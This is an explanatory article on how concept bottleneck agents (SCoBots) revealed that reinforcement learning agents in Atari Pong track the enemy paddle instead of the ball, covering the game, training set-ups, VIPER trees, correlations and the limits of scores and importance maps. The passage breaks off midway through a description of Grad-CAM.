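# The enemy-paddle shortcut in Atari Pong and how concept bottleneck policies exposed it

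## What is Atari Pong as a training task, and what was found in it?

Pong is a video game modelled on table tennis. Two players each move a paddle up and down one side of the screen and try to hit a ball past the other player. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a score, and researchers in the field have used the Atari 2600 console version of Pong as a standard test since 2013. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reported that a program can win this game by watching the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball, instead of the ball.

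### The game

Pong came to the Atari console on a cartridge of fifty ball games, and the cartridge's manual, Atari's *Video Olympics* (1977), gives the rules. Paddles move only vertically. A player scores a point when the opponent misses the ball or hits it out of bounds, and the first to reach 21 points wins. In the one-player game, which the manual calls Robot Pong, the person controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left one. Programs train on this game by playing in the person's place. Delfosse and colleagues call the computer player "the enemy", so its paddle is called the enemy paddle.

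People played Pong by turning a small wheel. The research software replaced the wheel with a set of joystick moves common to all Atari games (Farebrother and Castro, 2024, *CALE*). The Farama Foundation's *Pong* page lists six of those moves for Pong: do nothing, press the fire button, turn right, turn left, and each of the two turns with the button pressed. Turning moves the paddle up or down. According to Atari's manual, the button adds speed or a sharper angle to a return, but Delfosse and colleagues treat pressing it alone as the same as doing nothing. In practice the choices are up, down or stay, and *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists three actions for the game.

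The computer easily returns flat shots, so a player has to send the ball off at a steep angle to win a point. Delfosse and colleagues explain that this requires hitting the ball with one of the three pixels at either end of the 16-pixel-high paddle. They estimate that a beginner's attempt has about a 3% chance of producing a winning shot. In their experiment, a program acting at random took an average of 2,230 steps to win its first point.

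### Learning from the score

The program that learns is the *agent*. At each step the game is in some *state*, which includes where the ball and paddles are and which way they are moving. The agent picks an *action*, the game moves on, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) made it standard to use the change in the game score as the reward. In Pong, the reward is +1 when the agent wins a point, -1 when it loses one, and 0 at every other step. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into a probability for each action. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

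The *return* of a game is the sum of its rewards, which in Pong is points won minus points lost. It ranges from -21 to +21, and a win by 21 to 5 gives +16. Training algorithms usually discount future rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. Delfosse and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and report that a point lasts about 60 steps on average, so at the serve, a point that the agent will win counts for 0.99^60, or about 0.55. Published Pong scores are undiscounted.

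The reward in Pong depends only on who wins each point, so two policies that win the same points earn the same return, even if one reacts to the ball and the other to something else on the screen.

### What a deep agent receives

A *deep agent* is an agent whose policy is a convolutional neural network, which passes small learned filters over an image. Its only information about the game is the picture on the screen. The console draws 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours, sixty times a second. Mnih and colleagues converted each picture to greyscale, reduced it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacked the last four, which makes 28,224 numbers. They stacked the frames because a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still teaches this arrangement and gives the same reason for it.

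The network then computes an output for every available action. It is given no information about which pixels are the ball or a paddle, or that the game contains such objects. During training, it learns to use whichever features of the image help raise the score.

Delfosse and colleagues say their deep agents take four stacked black-and-white frames as input, but in an appendix passage about runs on an older version of the environment, they say the agents don't stack frames.

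Two training methods recur in the Pong work:

- DQN (deep Q-network), the method of Mnih and colleagues, trains the network to estimate the future reward that each action will bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.
- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly and limits how far any one update can move them.

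In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) report a Pong return of 18.9 for DQN and a perfect 21.0 for their refinement of it, and they describe DQN's play in Pong as optimal. Judged by return, the usual measure, the game had little left to study.

### Versions of the environment

Agents play Pong through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that runs Atari games in an emulator, sends the agent screens and rewards, and receives its actions. The ALE version affects how the scores should be interpreted.

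The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page notes that the same sequence of moves always produces the same game in the original games, so an agent could score highly by memorising one long sequence and ignoring the screen. To prevent this, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) proposed sticky actions in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. At every frame, the environment has a fixed probability of repeating the previous action instead of using the new one. This probability is usually 25%, the highest value at which human testers noticed no lag in the controls, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*.

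The older v4 environments have no sticky actions, while in v5 each frame has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of applying the new one. The v5 agent also chooses one action for every four frames (Delfosse and colleagues give the number as five). The probability that a new action fails to take effect in any of the four frames is 0.25^4, or about 0.4%. More often the paddle starts or stops a frame late, which matters because three pixels decide whether a shot wins.

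Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on both versions and report an average return of 20.9 on v4 and 16.4 on v5. *Dopamine* (2018) compared agents with and without sticky actions on several games and found that sticky actions typically lower performance. The drop on v5 is therefore probably due more to the harder environment than to poor training, although the two set-ups also differed in other details.

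Sticky actions were a defence against agents that ignore the screen. They do not prevent an agent from relying on the enemy paddle instead of the ball, because they disturb only the agent's own moves and the enemy paddle still follows the ball.

### Human-normalised scores

Atari games keep score on very different scales, from tens of points to hundreds of thousands, so researchers rescale the results. The *human-normalised score* sets random play at 0 and a human reference player at 100:

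human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

For Pong, Delfosse and colleagues use a return of -20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human player. Their PPO agent on v5, at 16.4, then gets

100 × (16.4 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7) = 100 × 37.1 / 35.3 ≈ 105

or slightly better than the human player. The 16.4 is itself an average over 60 games: three separately trained agents, each playing five games in each of four test environments. Each agent had trained for 20 million frames, which at the console's speed comes to some 93 hours of play.

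| Player | Return | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | -20.7 | 0 |
| Human reference player | 14.6 | 100 |
| PPO agent, v5 | 16.4 | 105 |
| PPO agent, v4 | 20.9 | 118 |
| Perfect game (21 to 0) | 21 | 118 |

One point of return is worth about 2.8 on this scale, and the maximum score is 118. An agent that scores near 0 loses 21 to 0 in most games.

The human score of 14.6 is less reliable than the other figures. Delfosse and colleagues credit it to van Hasselt and colleagues, whose table for games that open with a few idle moves gives 9.3 for Pong. The 14.6 appears in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. With 9.3 in the formula, the same PPO agent would score 124. Agents rank in the same order with either figure, but whether "slightly better than a human" is accurate depends on which one is used.

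### The finding

A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works in training because two things happen to occur together, and fails when they no longer do. Suppose a commuter reads on the train every morning and gets off when a certain fellow passenger stands up. She never checks the station signs, but for months she arrives at work on time, just as she would if she read them. When the other passenger goes on holiday or stays seated for one more stop, she misses her station.

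At NeurIPS 2024, Delfosse and colleagues reported that an agent trained on Pong was placing its paddle according to the position of the enemy's paddle. Their abstract calls this a "previously unknown misalignment problem", meaning that an agent optimises a side-goal which coincides with the intended goal in training and departs from it later. They identified the behaviour by reading the decision rules of a transparent agent they had built, the SCoBot, which can decide only from named objects and the relations between them. They then took SCoBots and deep agents trained on the normal game and tested them in altered games in which the enemy paddle is invisible or stands still after returning the ball. With the enemy paddle invisible, both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play. Deep agents have no such rules to read, so the claim that they too rely on the enemy paddle is an inference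 from the way they fail.

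## How does a concept bottleneck policy show what an agent acts on?

A concept bottleneck is a layer that makes a model base its decisions only on a list of named quantities that people can read. If the rule that turns those quantities into a decision is also readable, a person can see which quantities the decision depended on. Successive Concept Bottleneck agents (SCoBots) apply this idea, first developed for images, to games.

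### Concept bottleneck models

An ordinary image network grades arthritis directly from the pixels of an X-ray. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks that first predict ten clinical features of the knee, or concepts, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and then predict the grade from those ten numbers alone. For an image x, the predicted grade is f(g(x)), where g predicts the concepts from the image and f predicts the grade from the concepts. The image can influence the grade only through g(x), so they call this layer a bottleneck.

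A user can therefore overwrite one concept and see how the answer changes. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that value and have f recompute the grade. This works because the image affects the answer only through the concepts. Koh and colleagues point out that if a model also passes the raw image to its last step, this side channel prevents users from changing a single concept in isolation.

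The restriction had little effect on accuracy. On X-rays, the best bottleneck models had a slightly smaller error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441). On photographs of 200 bird species, where the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

A model with a concept bottleneck can still use a shortcut. Koh and colleagues give the hypothetical case of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. The model can still predict the grade from the swelling, but the bottleneck makes the swelling appear in the model as a named concept.

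Concept names can be misleading when a network has to learn the concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, and *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites several studies in which unwanted information leaked through the bottleneck. A unit labelled "wing colour" might also carry other information that helps f identify the species. The SCoBots that played Pong largely avoid this problem, because software supplies the objects' positions and fixed formulas compute everything else.

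### Why a game needs relations

Wing colour is a property of one object, but choosing the right move in Pong depends on a relation between two objects, the difference in height between the ball and the agent's paddle. When the ball is halfway up the screen, for example, the agent should move up if its paddle is below the ball and down if its paddle is above it.

A neural network can compute that difference from the two heights, but a standard decision tree cannot, because each of its tests compares one number with one threshold. To approximate "the ball is below the paddle" from two separate heights, the tree needs many tests, one pair for each possible height of the paddle. It needs only one test if the difference is already on the list.

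### The three steps of a SCoBot

Delfosse and colleagues split the policy into three steps, which they write as

s_t → Ω_t → Γ_t → a_t

Here s_t denotes the most recent game frames, Ω_t the objects in them, Γ_t the relations between those objects, and a_t the action.

The *object extractor* turns the frames into a list of objects. For each object, it gives the class (such as ball or enemy paddle), position in the current and previous frames, height, width, colour and, where available, orientation.

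The *relation extractor* applies a fixed list of functions to these objects:

| Function | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Distance | The gap between two objects, separately on the horizontal and vertical axes |
| Euclidean distance | The straight-line distance between two objects |
| Trajectory | The projection of one object onto the path of another |
| Centre | The midpoint between two objects |
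| Speed | How many pixels an object moved in one step |
| Velocity | The same movement with its direction |
| Colour | The name of an object's colour |

The results are the *relational concepts*. An expert can add functions to the list and let simple properties, such as an object's height, pass through unchanged.

*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) describes this software in more detail. Every relational concept has a fixed place in a long list of numbers. The full set includes the distance from each object to every other, so Pong's three moving objects give six ordered pairs. If the extractor fails to find an object, every relation that involves it becomes zero. The vertical distance is also zero when two objects are level, so on its own a zero there could mean either that a paddle is missing or that it is level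 with the other object.

The *action selector* uses the relational concepts to choose an action. In a SCoBot, it is a decision tree. If it were a neural network, a reader would know which quantities went in but not how the agent used them.

### Copying a network into a tree

Decision trees are hard to train by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried an existing method for this on a simple pole-balancing task, and it scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. Delfosse and colleagues therefore first use PPO to train a small neural network, with two layers of 64 units, that takes the relational concepts as input. They then copy its behaviour into a tree with VIPER, the algorithm Bastani and colleagues introduced.

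VIPER works as follows:

1. The network plays, and VIPER records each state together with the action the network chose.
2. VIPER draws a training set from these records, favouring states in which a wrong action would be costly, and fits a decision tree to it.
3. The tree plays. Its mistakes take it into states that the network seldom reached. VIPER records what the network would have done there and adds these examples to the data.
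4. VIPER repeats the fitting and playing many times and keeps the tree that does best in validation.

The weight of a state s in step 2 is

V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the future reward to expect after action a, and V(s) is the future reward if the network makes its own choice. The weight is therefore the loss from taking the worst action instead of the network's. PPO produces probabilities and not Q values, so VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability in place of Q.

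If the ball is about to reach the paddle and the network gives "up" a probability of 98% and the two other actions 1% each, the weight is ln(0.98/0.01), or about 4.6. While the ball is flying away, the probabilities might be 34%, 33% and 33%, for a weight of about 0.03. VIPER would draw the first state about 150 times as often as the second. This sampling keeps the trees small. Bastani and colleagues used VIPER on Pong and got the perfect return of 21 with a tree of 769 nodes, while an older method that treats all mistakes alike needed 7,967. A VIPER tree with 127 nodes reached 20.

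Even a few hundred nodes are a lot to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always compute the rules that led a VIPER tree to an action, but that a person cannot work through a deep tree's calculations unaided. Explaining a single decision is therefore much easier than describing the whole policy.

A copy can match an agent's score without deciding on the same grounds. The Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues had inputs describing only the ball and the agent's own paddle, while the DQN agent it copied saw the whole screen, including the enemy paddle. The tree matched that agent's perfect return, but it could not have shown whether the agent relied on the enemy paddle, because none of its tests could involve that paddle.

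The same caution applies to the small network inside a SCoBot, which may use the relational concepts differently from the tree that replaces it. This difference doesn't matter for the finished SCoBot, because the tree plays the game and its tests determine each action.

### One frame, worked through

All coordinates in this example are invented. The horizontal position x counts pixels from the left edge of the screen and the vertical position y counts pixels from the top, so a larger y is lower down. The object extractor returns:

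| Object | Previous position (x, y) | Current position (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | (94, 122) | (98, 126) |
| Agent's paddle ("player") | (140, 96) | (140, 96) |
| Enemy paddle | (16, 120) | (16, 124) |

The relation extractor then computes, among other things:

- the velocity of the ball: (98 − 94, 126 − 122) = (4, 4), so it is moving right and down
- the speed of the ball: √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 pixels per step
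- dist(ball, player).y = 126 − 96 = 30
- dist(enemy, player).y = 124 − 96 = 28

Suppose the tree first tests whether dist(enemy, player).y > 24, and its "yes" branch ends in the action "down". The distance here is 28, so the agent moves down. This is a good move, because the ball is also below its paddle.

The path through the tree shows that the move depended only on the vertical gap between the paddles. If the ball were at y = 60 and everything else stayed in place, the ball would be 36 pixels above the agent's paddle, but the gap between the paddles would still be 28, so the agent would still move down, away from the ball. A real path usually contains several tests. If any of them involved the ball, moving it could lead to a different branch, so a reader has to check the whole path before calling the ball irrelevant. Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut by reading a path of this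 kind in their Pong agent.

### What the bottleneck costs in score

Delfosse and colleagues compared SCoBots with deep agents on nine Atari games. They trained every agent for 20 million frames and averaged results over three runs. An *unguided* SCoBot uses the full set of concepts and the game's own reward. In a *guided* one, a human expert has changed the concepts or the reward.

| Game | Unguided SCoBot, v5 | Guided SCoBot, v5 | Deep agent, v5 | Deep agent, v4 |
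|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 51.4 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.5 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 |
| Skiing | -23,004 | -6,530 | -23,004 | -22,983 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | -0.9 | -1.2 |

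"Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents" concludes that SCoBots perform at least on par with deep agents on every game. The scores of the unguided agents on v5 support this, apart from a small deficit on Freeway. However, the guided agent scored only 69.0 on Boxing, against the deep agent's 90.3. On Pong, the unguided SCoBot led by 0.8 points, which is less than the standard deviation of either score (1.9 and 1.5), so the result is best treated as a tie.

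Some of the deep agents were weak baselines. On Skiing, both the deep agent and the unguided SCoBot did worse than random play, which scores -17,098. On Seaquest, both reached only about 4 or 5% on the human-normalised scale. Deep agents did far better on v4 in some games, including Pong, but there are no SCoBot scores for that version, so it is unclear whether a SCoBot would match them there. Using a decision tree is probably not the obstacle in Pong, since the VIPER tree achieved a perfect return in 2018.

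Unguided SCoBots also took longer to train than deep agents on average, at about 12.5 hours against 10.8 across the nine games. On Pong, the unguided SCoBot was faster, at 7 hours 41 minutes against 10 hours 55 minutes. The number of ordered pairs of objects grows roughly with the square of the number of objects, from 6 pairs for three objects to 90 for ten. On Seaquest, an unguided SCoBot needed 25 hours.

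When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relation extractor and left only the properties of single objects, the tree agents did worse on six of the nine games. The networks they were copied from did noticeably worse only on Seaquest. This fits the explanation that networks, unlike trees, can compute the missing differences themselves.

### What the results take for granted

The object extractor in these experiments is OCAtari, a program that reads the positions of objects from the game's memory instead of the screen image. Delfosse and colleagues call it "quasi-perfect". A deep agent has to learn to find the ball among the pixels, while a SCoBot is given the ball's coordinates. Grandien and colleagues describe such comparisons as unfair to deep agents. The nine-game scores show that an agent can choose good actions from accurate positions, but they do not measure how hard it is to get those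 positions from the screen.

Delfosse and colleagues tested how much accuracy matters by training agents on object positions with deliberate errors. Each object had a 5% chance of going undetected, and each coordinate received a random error with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. If the misses are independent, at least one of Pong's three moving objects is missing in about 14% of frames. The agents still learned comparable policies on every game except Kangaroo.

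The noise test used the neural networks, not the decision trees, so it does not measure how much such errors would harm a tree's play. A tree may be more sensitive to them, because a small change in one number can send it down another branch. In the invented frame above, the gap between the paddles was 28 and the threshold was 24, so with a 3-pixel error on each paddle, the measured gap would fall below the threshold about one time in six.

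People also choose the concepts. The functions in the table suit a game of moving objects in open space. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man would also need concepts that describe the maze. Reading the policy will not reveal a quantity that is missing from the list and that the tree cannot build from the others.

### Agents that learn to extract the concepts

Grandien and colleagues replaced OCAtari with an object detector that learns from the screen by reconstructing game images from separate objects, with help from the motion between frames. A second step sorts the objects into classes, and a third tracks each one from frame to frame. They trained on Pong for 10 million frames, with one run for each set-up. They also replaced VIPER with ECLAIRE, an algorithm that turns a neural network into if-then rules.

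The table gives their average Pong returns for networks with two hidden layers. "Pruned" means the agent received only the concepts people considered relevant, which for Pong exclude the enemy paddle.

| Agent | All concepts | Pruned concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Network, positions from OCAtari | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Network, learned detector | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Rules, positions from OCAtari | 4.8 | 15.0 |
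| Rules, learned detector | -7.6 | 14.4 |

In Pong, the learned detector lowered the networks' scores only slightly. Most of the loss came from turning the networks into rules, and that loss was severe when all concepts were available. The two best readable agents, which scored 15.0 and 14.4, could not have used the enemy paddle. Grandien and colleagues concede that their rule sets are hard to interpret because there are many rules, their conditions are long, and several rules with conflicting actions can apply to the same frame.

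*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of labels needed to train a concept network. Training one as Koh and colleagues did requires examples labelled with the correct concept values, and an earlier method used 10 million of them for Pong. LICORICE alternates between training the concepts and training the policy. It trains five concept networks and requests labels for the frames on which they disagree most. With 5,000 labels, it reached about 100% of the maximum return in Pong. When the language model GPT-4o supplied the labels instead of a perfect annotator, the agent reached only 13%, on a scale where a 21-0 defeat counts as zero.

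A high return did not require accurate concepts. LICORICE's concept values were wrong 24% of the time, and a simpler method that used all its labels on the first frames of play reached 98% of the maximum return with 54% of its values wrong. Some of these errors may be tiny, since each concept in Pong has dozens or hundreds of possible values and Ye and colleagues count anything but the exact value as an error. Still, the policy learns from the predicted values, errors included, so it can play well even when a concept's predicted values do not quite match its name.

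LICORICE also uses a neural network for the last step, so a user has to change concept values and watch the actions instead of reading a path through a tree. In Pong, this check could not identify the enemy paddle as something the agent relies on, because all seven concepts, which Ye and colleagues took from Bastani and colleagues, describe the ball or the agent's own paddle.

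## What did the Pong policy act on, and why can the enemy paddle stand in for the ball?

In the one Pong decision that Delfosse and colleagues print in full, the unguided SCoBot chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles. They conclude that the agent "is largely ignoring the ball's position". The enemy paddle can stand in for the ball because the game's program keeps the paddle at nearly the same height as the ball.

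### What the tree showed

The published evidence is a screenshot of one moment in a Pong game, shown with the path of tests that led to the agent's action. Beside it is a similar path from Skiing, where the agent steers right because its signed horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. The Pong path stood out because a human player would watch the ball, whereas a human skier would also steer by the flags.

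A single path through the tree explains only one decision, and the same tree may use the ball in other decisions. In the version Delfosse and colleagues published at NeurIPS, an overview drawing of the SCoBot design contains four rules for Pong. Only one involves the enemy paddle, and it checks whether the vertical distance between the two paddles is more than 24 pixels. The other three compare the vertical distance between the ball and the agent's paddle with thresholds of −3, 63 and 72 pixels.

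If that distance is the ball's height minus the paddle's, as in the worked frame above, it exceeds −3 whenever the ball is roughly level with the paddle or below it. Any competent player needs that information. The drawing does not identify which agent the rules came from. If they came from the agent with the shortcut, that agent used the ball for at least some of its decisions.

Delfosse and colleagues do not report how often the full tree tests each distance. Their code repository, *Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent SCoBot*, offers pre-trained agents for download, so anyone who obtains the unguided Pong tree could count the tests. The count could mislead, because a test at the top of a tree applies to every decision while one near the bottom may apply to very few. The ball can also affect the action through other concepts, such as its velocity or the midpoint between it and a paddle.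 A more informative experiment would take states from many games, move only the ball in each, recompute the concepts, and record how often the action changes, then do the same with the enemy paddle.

A single test is also weak evidence because of how decision trees are fitted. At each branch, the algorithm picks the test that best separates the recorded actions. If two distances nearly always agree, they separate the actions about equally well, and small chance differences in the data can decide which one the tree uses. A tree from another training run might test the ball instead of the enemy paddle at the same branch.

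### How the computer moves its paddle

After reading the tree, Delfosse and colleagues looked more closely at how the enemy paddle moved. They report that it follows the ball's vertical position with a small delay. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) describe a simple rule: the paddle goes down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it.

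Atari Archive's history of the cartridge, *Video Olympics Pong Sports*, gives a more detailed account, drawing on interviews with the cartridge's programmer, Joe Decuir, and on *Racing the Beam*, a 2009 book about the console. A computer could in theory play Pong perfectly, so Decuir made the opponent follow the ball imperfectly. The program lines up the top of the paddle with the ball but skips this step every eighth frame, so the paddle eventually drifts far enough to miss. It also realigns the paddle each time the ball bounces off a wall.

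These accounts fit together, because a paddle that moves towards the ball but regularly skips a step will look as if it follows with a small delay. They may differ on one detail, since "below its paddle" could mean below the whole paddle, which would leave a 16-pixel band in which the paddle stays still, unlike lining up the top edge.

Delfosse and colleagues go too far in describing the opponent's rule as previously unknown. According to Atari Archive, *Racing the Beam* reports that the developers of a 1999 compilation of Atari games copied the opponent's program for their own single-player Pong. The new part of the 2024 finding was that trained agents used the rule.

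JAXAtari, a modern reimplementation of the Atari games, gives the rule as code. It is not the original program, but it agrees with Atari Archive on the main points, except that it has no separate step for wall bounces. The enemy paddle moves 2 pixels towards the ball's height on seven of every eight frames, an average of 1.75 pixels a frame. A ball leaves a paddle with a vertical speed of 0, 1 or 2 pixels a frame, depending on where it hit. At 1 pixel a frame, the enemy stays within about 2 pixels of the ball. At 2 pixels a frame, it falls behind by 2 pixels every eight frames, so after 32 frames without a bounce it is 8 pixels behind, or half the height of a paddle. This lag lets a player win points with steep shots and limits how well the enemy paddle can stand in for the ball.

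### How closely the two heights agree

To measure the agreement, Delfosse and colleagues let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the enemy paddle every 10 frames, which gives about 10,000 pairs. They report three correlation coefficients:

| Coefficient | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 99.6% | How close the pairs lie to a straight line |
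| Spearman | 99.5% | The same, after replacing each height with its rank |
| Kendall | 96.4% | How often two pairs fall in the same order |

The Kendall coefficient of 0.964 means that if we pick two recorded moments at random, the one with the lower ball also has the lower enemy paddle about 98% of the time. This figure is (1 + 0.964)/2, assuming there are no ties.

The coefficients stay the same if the enemy paddle always sits a fixed distance above or below the ball. This offset doesn't make the paddle less useful to an agent, which can allow for it by learning a different threshold.

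Using a random agent probably raised the correlations. A random agent loses nearly every point, and in JAXAtari the next serve then goes straight back to the agent at a vertical speed of 1 pixel a frame, which the enemy can follow closely. If the original game serves in the same way, slow serves make up much of the sample. A trained agent produces longer rallies with more steep shots, and the enemy falls behind on those. Delfosse and colleagues give no correlation for games played by a trained agent, although those are the games in which the shortcut has to work.

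### What an agent gains by copying the enemy

An agent needs to be accurate in pixels, which a correlation of 0.996 does not guarantee. The following estimate is a rough calculation, not a figure from the published papers.

Suppose the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in the 156 pixels between heights 34 and 190, the range that Delfosse and colleagues use for their own estimate of winning shots. The standard deviation of its height is then 156/√12, or about 45 pixels. Predicting that height from the enemy paddle with a straight line leaves an error with a standard deviation of

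45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels

If the agent centres its 16-pixel paddle on the predicted height, it hits the ball whenever the error is below 8 pixels, which is two standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens about 95% of the time.

To win the point, the agent also needs a steep shot off one end of its paddle. An agent that aims for the centre plays one by accident when its error is between 5 and 8 pixels, which happens about 17% of the time. Delfosse and colleagues estimate that the enemy still catches about 22% of these shots. So each time the ball arrives, the copying agent has about a 13% chance of winning the point and a 4.6% chance of losing it, and otherwise the rally continues. It wins about 74% of points, so a typical game ends 21 to 7, a return of about +14.

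The result depends heavily on the exact correlation:

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the error | Chance of meeting the ball | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 3 pixels | 99% | +19 |
| 0.996 | 4 pixels | 95% | +14 |
| 0.994 | 5 pixels | 89% | +7 |

The unguided SCoBot's actual return was 17.2, which is within this range, so copying the enemy could explain most or all of the score. However, the estimate is too sensitive to show whether the agent also used the ball.

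Several of the assumptions are doubtful. The calculation treats the ball as a point, but JAXAtari draws it 4 pixels high. Counting any overlap as contact would raise the 95% to about 99%. The calculation also assumes that the agent's paddle always arrives in time, that the enemy returns every shot that is not steep, and that the errors on successive shots are independent. The errors are probably not normally distributed either. If the opponent works as JAXAtari's does, most gaps will be very small, but a few, on steep shots, will be much larger. The larger gaps are partly predictable because the enemy paddle trails the ball. A SCoBot receives the previous position of every object, so it could learn to aim a little ahead of a moving enemy paddle.

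### Does the ball's flicker explain the choice?

Delfosse and colleagues suggest that a SCoBot would prefer the enemy paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable feature.

One problem with this explanation is that the SCoBots took object positions from the game's memory rather than from the image. If the console fails to draw the ball in some frame, the ball's coordinates should still be in memory, because the game needs them to work out where the ball goes next. OCAtari also has a mode that finds objects in the image with handwritten rules, according to the documentation by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, but the SCoBots did not use it.

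Flicker could still affect the agent if the extractor reported the ball as missing whenever the screen did not show it. The ball's relational concepts would then drop to zero for a frame, making the enemy paddle the steadier input. Counting how often the extractor loses the ball during a rally would show whether this happens, but Delfosse and colleagues report no such count.

The scores are also evidence against the explanation. The guided SCoBot received no information about the enemy paddle, yet it scored as well on the normal game as the unguided one. If the ball's position were a poor signal in this set-up, an agent that had to rely on it should have scored worse.

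Flicker is a more plausible cause for a deep agent, because its network takes screen images as input. The effect may still be small, since a stack of four frames gives the network several chances to see the ball. Training agents on a version of Pong without flicker would test this directly, but Delfosse and colleagues did not do so.

### Why the reward does not settle it

An agent might come to rely on the enemy paddle without any advantage in doing so. Consider a very simple policy that moves the paddle down when the following number is positive and up when it is negative:

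z = w_ball × (b − p) + w_enemy × (e − p)

Here b, e and p are the heights of the ball, the enemy paddle and the agent's paddle, counted from the top of the screen. The two weights, which training adjusts, set how much the policy relies on the ball and on the enemy. Writing the gap between the enemy and the ball as d = e − b gives

z = (w_ball + w_enemy) × (b − p) + w_enemy × d

If d were always zero, only the sum of the weights would affect the action. Policies with the same total weight would take the same actions and earn the same reward, whether that weight was all on the ball, all on the enemy or split evenly between them. Training on that game could not favour one of these policies over another.

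In the real game, d is usually small but not zero. In the invented frame used earlier, the ball was at 126, the enemy at 124 and the agent at 96. With weights that add up to 1, z is 30 for the ball-only policy, 28 for the enemy-only policy and 29 for the even split, so all three move down. The policies disagree only when the agent's paddle is between the heights of the ball and the enemy paddle. If the ball is 2 pixels below the agent's position and the enemy is 2 pixels above it, the ball-only policy moves down and the enemy-only policy moves up, but a 16-pixel paddle will probably meet the ball either way.

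Following the ball therefore earns more reward than following the enemy paddle only when the gap is large enough to lose a point, which in the estimate above happens on about one arrival in twenty. This pushes training to shift weight towards the ball, but only weakly, because the signal comes from a small share of shots and arrives only when the point ends.

Training methods such as PPO change each weight in proportion to its input. When the two inputs are nearly equal, their weights change by nearly equal amounts, so a policy that starts out weighting neither input more heavily tends to end up relying on both. The network inside a SCoBot is more complicated than this formula, but it has the same tendency. Each test in a decision tree, however, uses a single quantity. When VIPER copies a network that relies on both distances, a test in the tree may use only one of them, and in the printed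 path that was the distance to the enemy paddle.

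## Why did high scores and importance maps not reveal the shortcut?

Researchers usually check a deep agent by its score and by an importance map, a picture of which parts of the screen most affect the network's output. The score could not reveal the shortcut because the enemy paddle followed the ball in the test games just as it had in training. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a good player would also watch.

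### What a score can tell apart

Delfosse and colleagues tested their agents in environments with new random seeds. A new seed changes chance events, such as when the environment repeats a move. But the same program still controls the enemy paddle, so an agent that relies on that paddle scores just as well.

Only the unguided SCoBot could use the enemy paddle, but the guided one scored almost the same, so nobody could tell the two apart by their scores.

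Even a perfect score does not show how an agent wins. In *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019), Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata trained an agent that won all 100 of its test games 21 to 0. After the first point of each game, it won every point the same way. It hit the ball once, high enough to bounce off the wall and down past the opponent, and then retreated to the lower right corner.

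Watching individual moves doesn't help much either, since a policy that follows the ball and one that follows the enemy paddle nearly always choose the same move. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) calls the Pong shortcut "undetectable" in a deep agent that reaches the maximum score and picks the correct action in the training game, which is a fair description if the only evidence is ordinary play.

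### How to make an importance map

Importance maps, also called saliency maps, can be made with gradient or perturbation methods. Gradient methods calculate how the network's output would respond to tiny changes in its input or inside the network. Perturbation methods alter part of the picture and measure how much the output changes.

Weitkamp and colleagues used a gradient method called Grad-CAM. The last convolutional layer of the network produces a stack of small grids, and each grid records how strongly one filter responds at each place on the screen. Grad-CAM turns them into a map for an action *a* in three steps:

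1. It takes h_a, the number the network gives to action *a* before converting such numbers into probabilities.
2. For each grid L_k, it calculates how much h_a would change if a cell's value rose slightly, and averages this over all the cells to get a weight α_k.
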